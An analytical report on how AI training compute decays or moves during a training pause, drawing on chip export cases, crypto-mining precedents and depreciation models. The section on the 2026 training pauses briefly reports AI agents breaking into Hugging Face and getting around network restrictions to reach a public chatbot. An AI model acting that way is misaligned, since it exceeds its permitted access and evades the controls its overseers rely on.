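HBM contributes to the shortage out of proportion to its volume. Micron has told investors that HBM3E, a recent generation, takes about three times as many wafers as the same amount of DDR5, the ordinary memory in PCs. The HBM dies are larger, and more of them fail during stacking. A memory maker that moved its wafers from HBM to DDR5 would therefore get about three times as many bits from them.

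Memory makers print HBM and DDR5 wafers with mostly the same equipment. But the dies are different, so a partly made HBM wafer can't become DDR5. The memory maker has to finish or scrap it and start a new wafer, which takes about three months to make. After the switch to DDR5, the machines that etch the holes and stack the dies are used much less.

If AI orders fell by a quarter, an eighth of all memory capacity would become free, giving other buyers 25% more. At the same amount of memory per device, phone and PC makers could use most of their share of the freed capacity to return shipments to their 2025 level, which is about 16% above 2026. Some would also restore memory they had cut from their cheaper models.

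If all AI orders stopped, other buyers would have twice as much capacity available, far more than they could use at close to today's prices. Memory makers would then have to leave some of it idle, as they did when demand collapsed after the pandemic and Micron cut the number of wafers it started by nearly 30%.

Returning to HBM takes longer than leaving it. The first new stacks would appear five to six months after the memory maker started the wafers, and customers would then want to test them. Samsung reportedly needed about a year and a half to get Nvidia's approval for its 12-layer HBM3E. Resuming a product that Nvidia had already approved should be much quicker, but after a long interruption Nvidia would probably want a newer generation of HBM, which would need new tests.

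Memory makers might also be reluctant to return. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would close its consumer business, Crucial, to supply bigger customers in faster-growing markets. A company that made that choice and then lost its AI orders would probably ask for large deposits or long contracts before making it again.

### Packaging lines have few other customers

Most phone and PC processors use cheaper packages than CoWoS, made on different lines. Some network switches, programmable chips and supercomputer processors do need CoWoS, but they are a small market, and many of them go into AI data centres.

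Packaging capacity can move from one AI chip to another. In January 2025, Huang said that Nvidia would convert capacity for CoWoS-S, the version that Hopper chips use, to CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs. Such conversions help when one AI chip replaces another, but not when demand for all AI chips falls. TSMC could use some of the cleanroom space and general-purpose machines for other packages, but it would have to rebuild the CoWoS line later.

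Because the packaging lines lack other customers, a developer that wanted new accelerators after a two-year pause might find the lines free. It might still have to wait for wafers and HBM, because phone and PC makers would have contracts for that capacity. Until deliveries resumed, owners of old chips could charge higher rents, as they did during the shortage of early 2026.

### Nvidia's H20

The best evidence of how quickly capacity moves comes from Nvidia's H20, a chip that lost its market almost overnight. Nvidia designed it for China, cutting its computing power enough to comply with earlier US export rules. On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the chip there. Nvidia (2025) reported that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the change and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

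It also took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and materials it already had and for purchases it had committed to. It had expected to lose $5.5 billion but saved about $1 billion by reusing some of the materials (Fortune, 2025), which is less than a fifth of the expected loss.

Selling the chips elsewhere was difficult because customers outside China could buy better ones. Bryson, an analyst quoted by Fortune, added that a big discount could take sales away from Nvidia's other products. But Nvidia (2025) reported in August that it had sold about $650 million of H20s to one customer outside China in the quarter after the charge, which let it reverse $180 million of that charge.

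After Nvidia cancelled its H20 orders and gave up its reserved production slots, TSMC assigned the slots to other chips within about three months, by July, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's H20 Production Faces Challenges?* (2025), which relays reporting by The Information. TSMC's 4-nanometre lines were full by then.

That month, the US government said it would allow sales again. Huang estimated that restarting the H20 supply chain would take nine months, and said Nvidia would restart it only once it had enough confirmed orders. His estimate fits the production times above, since HBM, packaging and testing together take six to eight months and Nvidia would also have had to wait for a production slot.

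Reports differ on what happened next. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Won't Restart China H20 AI Chip Production, Says Report* relays a report that Nvidia might sell only its remaining stock, including some chips that TSMC had not yet packaged. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Adds 300K H20 Orders on China Demand Surge* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock and had ordered 300,000 more. If that stock figure is right, the $4.5 billion charge comes to about $6,400 to $7,500 per chip in stock, though part of the charge was for materials that never became chips.

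Either way, a restart would have been a mistake, because Nvidia's annual report lists only about $60 million of H20 sales under the new licences. A supplier that has seen this would be right to want firm orders before restarting a line. After a safety pause, those orders might come slowly if developers thought another pause could follow.

### The H200 repeats the problem

In December 2025, the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much faster chip that Nvidia also sells in other countries. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) estimated that Chinese customers would buy $40 billion to $50 billion worth of H200s if supply were unlimited, but noted that they would compete with Nvidia's existing customers for the chips.

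Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, and Nvidia had 700,000 of the chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia plans H200 production ramp at TSMC*. New production was due to begin in the second quarter of 2026 and would take about five months, so the first new chips would have arrived roughly nine to eleven months after the rule changed, close to Huang's estimate for the H20.

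In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the capacity at TSMC to Vera Rubin. Reuters relayed the story in *Nvidia Shifts to Next-Gen Vera Rubin Production After H200 Sales Blocked* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. The H200 uses a 4-nanometre process and Rubin a 3-nanometre one, so TSMC couldn't have just swapped the masks. It may have converted some tools, or Nvidia may have moved packaging capacity or spending rather than wafer lines.

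The charge for the H200 was $0.4 billion, less than a tenth of the charge for the H20. One likely reason is that Nvidia could sell H200s to customers in other countries, who were short of chips. It may also have made fewer H200s for China.

The first H200 deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's US licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. In the quarter to July, before these deliveries, Nvidia reported that Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, or less than $0.9 billion. That is at most about 33,000 H200s at The Decoder's reported price of $27,000 per chip.

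This makes a later estimate hard to believe. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* reported in November that about 600,000 H200s, worth about $16 billion at the same price, were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia could have shipped many more from August onwards, and some of the chips might belong to resellers, but licences for "small amounts" would hardly cover that many. The article also reports that the price quoted for an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China had roughly tripled in a year, so if that many chips were in Hong Kong, they weren't helping mainland buyers.

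On 17 November, the day after new US export rules came out, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Both chips lost their market during a boom, when TSMC had plenty of other AI orders to fill the lines. They show that capacity can move to other products in about three months and take nine months to come back. These two cases are weak evidence of whether phone and PC makers would use the capacity if all AI orders fell together. TSMC would also have more spare capacity then, so a restart might take less than nine months.

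### Contracts that slow the switch

Nvidia has promised to buy far more than it had when it lost the H20 market. *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, a summary of that quarterly report, lists $50.3 billion in manufacturing, supply and capacity commitments. Supply-related commitments were $95.2 billion by January 2026, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. They rose to $119 billion in April, $279 billion in July and, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), $390 billion by November. Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts the total at $540 billion, including commitments to customers.

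Nvidia's July figures show when the money is due:

| Period | Supply and capacity commitments |
|---|---|
| August 2026 to January 2027 | $92 billion |
| Year to January 2028 | $87 billion |
| Year to January 2029 | $88 billion |
| After January 2029 | $12 billion |

Most of the $279 billion is for memory and manufacturing facilities. If AI orders stopped, Nvidia could take delivery of the parts, pay suppliers to hold capacity for it, or try to get out of the contracts. According to its quarterly report, Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some agreements before it places firm orders, though this may cost extra. The report doesn't give the share of the $279 billion that these agreements cover.

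The cost of cancelling an order should depend on what else the supplier can do with its production line. Suppose a memory maker has agreed to sell Nvidia $10 billion of HBM and could earn $9 billion by making ordinary memory on the same wafers. If Nvidia cancels, the memory maker loses only $1 billion, so the two companies should be able to agree on a fairly small payment. A packaging company with no other customers would save only the cost of materials and lose the rest of the contract's value, so it would hold Nvidia to the contract.

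If AI orders fell only partly and other buyers were still short of memory, suppliers would probably shift capacity to those buyers quickly despite the contracts. In a general slump, memory prices would fall and suppliers would have more reason to insist on payment. Nvidia might then accept chips and memory it had no immediate use for, which would add to the stock available when training resumed.

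### What an idle line loses

A fab that switches to phone chips keeps its machines running and its engineers busy. But if a packaging line sits idle, TSMC would probably move the line's crew to other work, and the machines would need cleaning, repairs and recalibration before they could make sellable products again.

A chip factory can take weeks to recover from even a short stop. When a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, production didn't return to normal until about the end of March. A planned shutdown would do less damage, but a two-year one would leave much more to check.

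Yield, the share of chips that work, would also suffer. A simple estimate for a processor die is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. An H100's die is about 8.1 square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 44% of the dies would be perfect. If the defect rate rose to 0.15 after a restart, only 30% would be. For a phone chip of one square centimetre, the same change lowers the yield only from 90% to 86%.

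In practice, Nvidia can sell many imperfect dies by switching off the faulty parts, so the loss would be smaller than this. But large AI chips are much more sensitive to problems in a fab than phone chips are. Making phone chips therefore helps keep a process in good condition, because engineers can keep finding and removing defects while production continues.

Stacking and packaging have a similar problem, since one failure can ruin a whole set of good parts. If each of the twelve layers in an HBM stack has a 99% chance of bonding correctly, 89% of stacks work. At 98%, 78% do. A packaging failure is even more expensive because it can waste finished processors and several HBM stacks at once.

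The biggest loss may be the lines that companies never build. Chipmakers expect to need more capacity every year, and in a slump they would cancel or delay orders for new equipment. The most advanced lithography machines take a year or more to arrive, and TSMC says a new fab takes two to three years to build. Equipment makers would cut back too, so a chipmaker that reordered after the interruption might wait even longer.

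JPMorgan expects AI chip shipments to grow by 43% in 2027. Two years of growth at that rate would roughly double shipments, so if an interruption froze capacity for those two years, the factories would restart with about half the output they would otherwise have had. They could return to their old production rate within a year, but making up the missing growth might take several more.

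## What have past cases of suddenly idle hardware shown?

Idle hardware has returned to use within months when someone with spare electricity could run it for the same purpose. After China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, the bitcoin network regained its lost computing power in about seven months. The graphics cards that mined Ethereum had no other use of similar size, and their resale prices collapsed. Neither case closely matches AI chips, which can do many kinds of work. The 2026 training pauses are a closer match, but they lasted only weeks, and the companies have published very little about how they used their chips during that time.

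### China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run machines that guess numbers, and a lucky guess earns the owner new coins. The network's hash rate is the number of guesses all the machines make per second. On 21 May 2021, a committee of China's State Council promised a crackdown on mining, and the main mining provinces soon ordered mines to close. By early July, the hash rate had fallen from about 180 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second to about 90.

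That November, the Financial Times reported that 14 large mining companies had moved more than two million machines out of China, mostly to the US, Canada, Kazakhstan and Russia. If those machines supplied the missing 90 exahashes, they averaged about 45 trillion guesses per second each, which is plausible for a mix of old and new models.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of the hash rate from the internet addresses of mining machines:

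| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

China's reported share of Bitcoin mining went from zero in August 2021 to 22% in September. Miners could hardly have rebuilt that much in a month, and Cambridge suspects that many had kept running and hidden behind foreign IP addresses. The August figure is therefore probably wrong. The fall in the total hash rate was real, though, because the total doesn't depend on miners' addresses.

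The price of new mining machines roughly halved between May and July. The ban was only part of the reason, because bitcoin had also lost about half its value since April. By November, bitcoin was at a record high and machine prices had regained most of their losses.

The hash rate returned to 180 exahashes per second in December. Manufacturers had delivered many new machines by then, so some of the machines from China may still have been idle. Some that reached Kazakhstan fell idle again in January 2022, when the country cut miners off because it was short of electricity.

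Owners had a strong reason to hurry. A machine's daily income is

(h / H) × coins issued per day × coin price

where h is the machine's own hash rate and H is the network's. The network issued about 900 coins a day. In July 2021, at about $33,000 a coin, a new machine making 100 trillion guesses per second earned about $33 a day and used about $4 of electricity. With H at its May level, it would have earned half as much. By switching off half the network, China had doubled the income of the other half.

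A training halt in one country could have a similar effect on AI chips, since customers elsewhere would still want them. The owners might not need to ship the chips, because foreign customers could rent them over the internet unless the rules of the halt forbade it. Shipping the chips would be harder than shipping mining machines. One person can carry a mining machine, and it needs only a power supply and a slow internet connection. A rack of GB300s weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling. In a worldwide halt, the chips could not go back to training in another country.

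### How fast the idle machines aged

*Depreciation* (2025), a post on David Rosenthal's blog, describes how the programmer Paul Butler measured the ageing of bitcoin mining machines. For each quarter of bitcoin's history, Butler plotted the later output of a machine bought in that quarter as a percentage of its initial output. A machine's output falls as the network grows, just as an AI cluster drops in rank when training runs get bigger.

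This kind of ageing stops when the total computing power in use stops growing. A machine that spent May to December 2021 in a shipping container lost seven months of income, but it could still mine as many coins a day as before. If it had stayed there until May 2022, when the hash rate was about 220 exahashes per second, it would have mined about 82% as many. Machines that kept running outside China briefly mined twice as many coins a day as before the ban.

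Rosenthal thinks Butler's curves are too optimistic because they count a machine as useful until it mines almost nothing. He would cut each curve off at about 40% of initial output, where he thinks the coins no longer pay for the electricity. He prefers Alex de Vries and Christian Stoll's estimate that a machine's economic life is about five quarters.

Rosenthal's test is the right one, but the cut-off moves with the price of bitcoin. In November 2021, an Antminer S9, a model from 2016, could earn about $4.60 a day while using about $1.60 of electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. It was still worth running after five years, four times as long as de Vries and Stoll estimated. Likewise, a rise in rental prices can bring an old AI chip back into use.

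Rosenthal also applies the argument to loans secured on AI chips. He imagines a borrower who defaults after a year, when the next generation is six months from shipping. A lender using five-year straight-line depreciation would value the chips at 80% of their purchase price, but Rosenthal expects a buyer to value them at only about 20%. His estimate is untested because no lender has yet had to sell AI chips on a large scale. Mining machines lost a much smaller share of their value in mid-2021, even though many owners were trying to sell or move them at the same time.

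### Ethereum's switch in September 2022

Until 15 September 2022, people mined Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, mostly with GPUs. That day the network switched to a system in which people who lock up coins approve transactions, and it stopped paying miners. Just before the switch, miners' machines were making about 900 trillion guesses per second. A popular gaming card made about 60 million, so the total was equivalent to about 15 million of those cards.

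Many miners moved to smaller currencies that still paid for GPU work. The hash rate of Ethereum Classic, the largest of these, rose several-fold within a day and then fell by about half over the following weeks. These rough figures for a common card, Nvidia's RTX 3080, show why so many miners gave up:

| | Ethereum before the switch | Ethereum Classic soon after |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to all miners per day | $20 million | $0.6 million |
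| Guesses per second, whole network | 900 trillion | 200 trillion |
| Income of one RTX 3080 per day | $2.20 | $0.29 |
| Its electricity per day, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.55 | $0.55 |

At that electricity price, an RTX 3080 mining Ethereum Classic could break even only if the network's total rate fell to about 106 trillion hashes per second. Ethereum Classic could therefore support only about an eighth of the computing power that had mined Ethereum. The other currencies paid even less in total, so most cards had to stop mining, and many went to gamers.

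The RTX 3080 launched at $699 in 2020 and sold second-hand for more than twice that at the height of the mining boom. By the time of the switch, it sold for less than its launch price. Most of the fall came before the switch, because miners had known for years that it was coming and the price of ether, Ethereum's coin, had dropped by about two thirds since November 2021. Nvidia also announced its next generation of gaming cards five days after the switch. The resale figures don't show how much each cause contributed, but they suggest that chip prices would start to fall before a training pause if buyers and sellers expected it.

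Few of the cards could do serious AI work. Ethereum mining needed only about 5 GB of memory, and most cards had 6 to 12 GB, less than the 14 GB that a language model with 7 billion parameters takes up at 16 bits per parameter. Miners also connected their cards through cheap adapters that carried less than 1 GB per second, compared with 600 GB per second between A100s. The slow connections hardly affected mining, but they would severely slow training across several cards. Image generators could run on a single gaming card, but demand for them was far too small to occupy millions of cards.

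No reliable count exists of how many cards moved to AI, but the share was probably well under a fifth, since few had 16 GB of memory or more. Some mining companies fared better in AI than their cards did. CoreWeave, for example, began by mining Ethereum but built its AI business mostly by buying new data-centre GPUs. Its experience in running large numbers of GPUs was worth more in AI than its old gaming cards.

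AI chips are in a much better position than these mining cards were, because inference already uses much of the world's AI computing power. Chips whose only advantage is in training are a closer parallel. If everyone stopped training, their owners would have to compete on price for inference work, as miners did on Ethereum Classic.

### China's unused AI data centres

China's AI data centres were underused from the start because they lacked customers, not because anyone ordered them to stop. A March 2025 article in MIT Technology Review reported that, after ChatGPT appeared, Chinese local governments and companies announced more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and that at least 150 were finished by the end of 2024. It cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of the newly built computing power was unused. Reuters reported in July 2025 that such centres were using only 20%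 to 30% of their capacity.

Those figures may not measure the same thing, even though they seem to agree. A centre can rent out every chip and still have low utilisation if its tenants run them only part of the time. The 80% figure is best read as an upper limit.

Most of the hardware stayed where it was. Officials planned a national network to pool and sell the spare capacity. By then, the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to about 75,000, or from about $4.30 to $1.80 per chip per hour. US rents fell by at least as much in the same period, so the empty centres probably explain only part of the drop.

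MIT Technology Review gave several reasons for the glut. Investors had expected many Chinese companies to train their own large models, but after DeepSeek's success, many decided to use existing models instead. Some owners knew little about AI and built their centres badly. Many centres were also far from customers, in western and central China, where electricity is cheap.

Distance is the least convincing of these explanations, since even 2,000 kilometres of fibre adds only about 20 milliseconds to the response time. Poor networks, missing software and a lack of experienced staff seem more likely to have kept customers away.

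It's unclear how much of this capacity has since come into use. The rise in H200 server prices suggests that good Nvidia chips are scarce in mainland China again, but it's little help in judging whether weaker chips in badly built centres are being used.

The Chinese case involves the most similar hardware of the three older cases, and it weakens the assumption that chips no longer needed for training will simply move to inference. It is less relevant to frontier developers like OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have experienced staff, working software and many paying users, than to clusters owned by investors who would have to find all three after their training customers left.

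### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

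OpenAI hasn't said how many chips the paused work had been using. The best evidence of how those chips were used afterwards comes from Heath (2026), *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, a TIME article about the company's shift of resources towards safety. According to the newsletter The Deep View, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Heath that the slowdown had moved a significant amount of computing power to alignment research and monitoring. Altman gave no figures, and he had an obvious reason to stress safety.

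Part of that shift will probably last. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. After a pause, a developer may therefore have less computing power left for training even if every chip still works.

The investigation of the break-in was too small to occupy many chips. Experts told Forlini that its computing probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At $2.74 an hour per chip, that would rent 4,000 to 16,000 H100s for two weeks.

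OpenAI resumed work in stages, reviewing each workload and moving safety and alignment research to its more secure systems first. A significant number of workloads involving Astra, its most capable new model, were still paused in mid-August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported. Security work caused the delay, and the chips were ready the whole time.

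OpenAI could have used any spare chips to serve customers. Osmonbekov (2026) reported on 11 September, in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*, that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to one of its most expensive plans because demand for Astra was straining its systems. It is not known whether OpenAI moved any research chips to serving customers.

The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. It began after an agent got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI stopped training its latest models, evaluating them, and running any inference in which they used tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. This pause was broader than the first, so the affected teams had less other work to run on their chips. No report says how the chips were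 used during the pause.

OpenAI said it would resume only when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). It also decided to begin a new run with more alignment work instead of restarting the one that had gone wrong. A developer can therefore lose more than 11 days of computing even from an 11-day pause, because abandoning a run partly wastes the work already done on it.

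Nolan reported that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. Anthropic described the affected work in less detail than OpenAI did. According to 北京商报, it froze the setup of some reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. Anthropic hasn't said how it used the chips during the pause.

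These pauses were far too short to age the hardware much. With the largest training runs growing fivefold a year, a cluster loses about 6% of its rank relative to those runs if it sits idle for two weeks, and about 5% if it sits idle for 11 days. Both companies could expect to resume soon, so they had little reason to rent out their clusters, reassign staff or cancel chip orders. They might do all three in a pause of several years.

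The pauses had no visible effect on rents. An index of B200 rents stood at $6.01 an hour in mid-October, close to its March record of $6.11 and 40% above its January low, according to *媒体爆料* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Only two companies paused, and they stopped only part of their work, so this is weak evidence about how a broad halt would affect rents.

### Racks without power at Amazon

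In October 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon was storing new Nvidia GB300 racks in warehouses, citing internal emails and a recording of a staff meeting. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had expected to receive about $5 billion worth in August and about $3 billion worth each month after that. According to *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026), some sites had space for more racks but not enough electricity to switch them on. At least one team had no clear forecast of when it could install them.

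It is unclear how many racks were waiting at any one time, because the emails gave the value of expected deliveries, and some racks may have spent only days in a warehouse. If everything due from August to October was still in storage, it would have been worth $11 billion, or roughly 150,000 GPUs at about $75,000 each. Those GPUs would need about 0.3 gigawatts of power. Amazon already runs data centres with 13.9 gigawatts of capacity, according to Cleanview Research figures cited by 华尔街见闻, so even this upper estimate is about 2% of Amazon's total.

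Amazon used to take ownership of racks only once they reached a data centre. It now does so earlier to secure supply, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). An Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice". At the October rent, each stored B200 would forgo about $4,400 in income a month, and a GB300 probably more.

A lack of customers is an unlikely explanation. Amazon's chief executive said that AWS capacity was largely sold out for 2027 and that customers had already bought a good part of 2028, according to DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims*. His statement excludes EC2, Amazon's main service for renting servers, but the high rents also suggest strong demand. Customers can't rent chips that are sitting in a warehouse, so a large stock of them can exist alongside a shortage.

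There are no figures yet for how soon the racks went into service. The investment firm Bernstein points out that permits, cooling, electrical equipment, construction and chips follow different schedules. In West Texas, Amazon is paying for workers' housing because it can't find enough plumbers and electricians nearby.

This case applies best to a pause in which factories keep delivering chips. Developers might buy millions of accelerators during such a pause and still be unable to run them all when it ended. How many they could run would depend on whether they had kept building data centres and power supplies.

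Companies that stop construction could also lose electricity they had already secured. According to 华尔街见闻, AWS tracks contracts under which it can lose its share of grid power if a project misses its deadlines. A company that stopped building during a long pause might keep all its chips but have to return to the end of the queue for power.

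## How much usable training compute is left after an interruption?

An owner who idles one million accelerators for three years could probably return between 380,000 and 880,000 of them to frontier training. More chips would be unavailable because of contracts with customers than because of failures. If factories keep delivering chips during those years, the new chips would far outweigh the failures, and the failure rate would hardly matter. Decay would therefore do little to prevent a pause from building up unused computing power unless chip production also stopped.

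### Putting the losses together

The number of chips that can go back to training after T years is

usable stock = N × S(T) × A

N is the number of chips at the start. An owner knows its own N, but the world's N is an estimate. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, cites Epoch AI's count of more than 60 very large AI data centres, open or under construction in July 2026. Together they have the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the AI computing power deployed worldwide, which implies a world total of about 44 million H100s. That total may be a little high. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, which would have grown to about 40 million by the end of July at the 3.3-fold yearly rate that Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

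If the yearly failure rate λ is constant, the share of chips that still work after T years is S(T) = exp(−λT). Estimates of λ are 0.82% from the H100s in the Delta cluster, about 4% from the Titan supercomputer's GPUs, and 9% from the most pessimistic reading of Meta's Llama 3 records.

A is the share of working chips that the owner can return to training. No one seems to have published an estimate of it, so the values here are guesses based on contract terms. A would be 90% for an owner whose tenants all accept 90 days' notice, as Anthropic does at Colossus 1, if damaged servers and missing network parts delayed the other 10% of its chips. If an owner has rented out half its chips on five-year contracts, A can't exceed 50% until those contracts end.

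To compare the old chips with new ones, the owner multiplies by P^(−T), where P is the yearly improvement in chips. It then adds M, the chips it has bought during the interruption and can use for training:

usable stock, in new chips = N × S(T) × A × P^(−T) + M

"One new chip" here means the amount of new hardware that the price of one old chip will buy. Chips bought early in the interruption will have aged too, so each should count as less than one in M.

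If an owner starts with one million chips and the annual failure rate is 9%, S(3) is exp(−0.27), or 0.76, so about 760,000 chips still work after three years. If A is 50%, the owner can use 380,000 of them. If P is 1.49, as Epoch AI estimates, a dollar then buys 3.3 times as much performance, so the 380,000 old chips are worth about 120,000 new ones. At a site where electricity is the limit, P is about 1.4 and the old chips are worth about 140,000 new ones.

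| One million chips at the start | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low losses (0.82% fail a year, A = 90%) | 890,000 | 880,000 | 860,000 |
| The same, in new chips | 600,000 | 270,000 | 120,000 |
| Middling losses (4% fail a year, A = 70%) | 670,000 | 620,000 | 570,000 |
| The same, in new chips | 450,000 | 190,000 | 80,000 |
| High losses (9% fail a year, A = 50%) | 460,000 | 380,000 | 320,000 |
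| The same, in new chips | 310,000 | 120,000 | 40,000 |

The high-loss row probably understates how many chips the owner would have in year five. Five-year contracts signed at the start would have expired by then, so A could rise to 90%, leaving the owner with 570,000 chips instead of 320,000. That is more than it had after three years, because the expiring contracts release more chips than failures have destroyed.

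A halt to all research and training at the five biggest developers would free at most a quarter of the world's AI computing power, the equivalent of about 11 million H100s on Liang's figures. If losses were high, about 4 million of those would still be available three years later, nearly three times the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre.

### Which input matters most?

For each input, the table below shows how many times more usable training compute is left at the best value than at the worst, with the other inputs unchanged.

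| Input | Range | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly failure rate | 0.36% to 9% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| A | 50% to 90% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| P | 1 to 1.66 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 12.6 |

The range for P runs from no improvement in chips to the top of Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval. In a short interruption, the contracts matter most. If chips improve at their usual pace, that improvement matters more than the contracts after about a year and a half. The failure rate would take almost seven years to matter as much as the contracts, even though most public argument about AI chips is about how soon they break.

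Lease terms therefore matter more than storage conditions for an owner who wants to keep its training capacity. Over three years, raising A from 50% to 90% adds 80% to the usable stock, while cutting the failure rate from 9% to 0.82% adds 28%.

P only affects how the old chips compare with a rival's newer ones, so an owner who just wants to finish a particular training run can ignore it.

### Depreciation rates in models of AI computing

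Published models treat ageing chips in very different ways. The harshest is Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which simulates how AI investment, automation and economic growth affect one another. In GATE, the world's stock of computing power, Q, follows the rule

change in Q per year = new computing power − 0.3 × Q

Without purchases, 41% of the stock would be left after three years and 22% after five.

Epoch AI attributes the 30% to both failures and obsolescence, but in the appendix it derives the figure from failures alone. It says Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, and one divided by 2.8 is a little over 0.3. Titan's GPUs can't have failed at that rate. Over the machine's more than 100,000 GPU-years, a rate of 30% a year would have produced more than 30,000 failures, and the records contain 4,220. Perhaps the 2.8 years is an average of only the GPUs that failed, leaving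 out the majority that didn't.

A reasonable rate of obsolescence is 30% a year. A stock that decays at 0.3 a year shrinks almost exactly as fast as working chips lose value relative to new ones that get 1.35 times better each year. But GATE already accounts for better chips by making each new dollar buy more computing power, while leaving the computing power of old chips unchanged. Simulating a three-year halt in chip production at GATE's default rate would therefore remove more than half of the stock, even though most of it would still work.

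A high attrition rate is partly justified in a boom, when owners sometimes scrap working chips because newer ones make better use of the same electricity. Chips then leave service faster than they fail. But this reason disappears if no new chips arrive, and a model with one fixed rate can't show retirements slowing down during a supply shock.

Epoch AI instead used a bell curve of lifespans to estimate Nvidia's installed computing power, with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of one and a half. Five years is roughly the geometric mean of the time between failures per GPU on Titan (2.9 years) and in Meta's Llama 3 run (about nine years). Epoch AI notes that many of those failures may not have permanently disabled the GPU, so both figures are lower bounds on lifespan. Five years is probably too short, then, as an average physical lifespan.

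The bell curve accounts for a chip's age, while a constant rate gives new and old chips the same chance of surviving an interruption. Under the bell curve, 91% of chips that were new when a three-year interruption began would survive it, but only 51% of chips that were already two years old would. If AI chips do wear out in their fifth or sixth year, it would be a mistake to apply the figures in the first table to an old cluster.

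| Source of the rate | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta's H100s, 0.82% a year | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Titan's recorded failures, 4% a year | 96% | 89% | 82% |
| Llama 3 interruptions, 9% a year | 91% | 76% | 64% |
| Epoch AI's bell curve, for new chips | Over 99% | 91% | 50% |
| GATE, 30% a year | 74% | 41% | 22% |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, leaves retired chips in its totals because sales have grown so fast that few chips have reached the end of their typical lifespan, which Epoch AI puts at three to six years. At 3.3-fold yearly growth, chips more than two years old provide only 9% of the total computing power.

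Because of the same growth, even a large error in the assumed lifespan has little effect on estimates of today's stock. When Epoch AI changed the mean lifespan in its Nvidia estimate from three years to nine, total computing power rose only from about 3 × 10^21 to 4 × 10^21 operations per second, and the growth rate stayed the same. The error would matter more in an interruption without new chips. With a mean of three years, 9% of new chips would still be working after five years, compared with almost all of them if the mean were nine.

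### If the factories keep running

Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the year. More than 60% of the capacity at the end of the year therefore came from chips added during that year.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected slightly slower growth, with the world's stock of AI computing power growing 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s to 100 million by the end of 2027. It splits this into 1.35-fold growth from better chips and 1.65-fold growth from making more of them. The world seems to be ahead of that schedule. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

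The next table starts with a stock of 1 and gives its size after a three-year interruption. The figures count better chips as more computing power and apply the same failure rate to new and old chips. "Last year's level" means the factories keep adding as much computing power each year as they did in the year Li measured. In the bottom row, deliveries grow fast enough that, before subtracting failures, the stock grows 2.25-fold each year, the rate in AI 2027.

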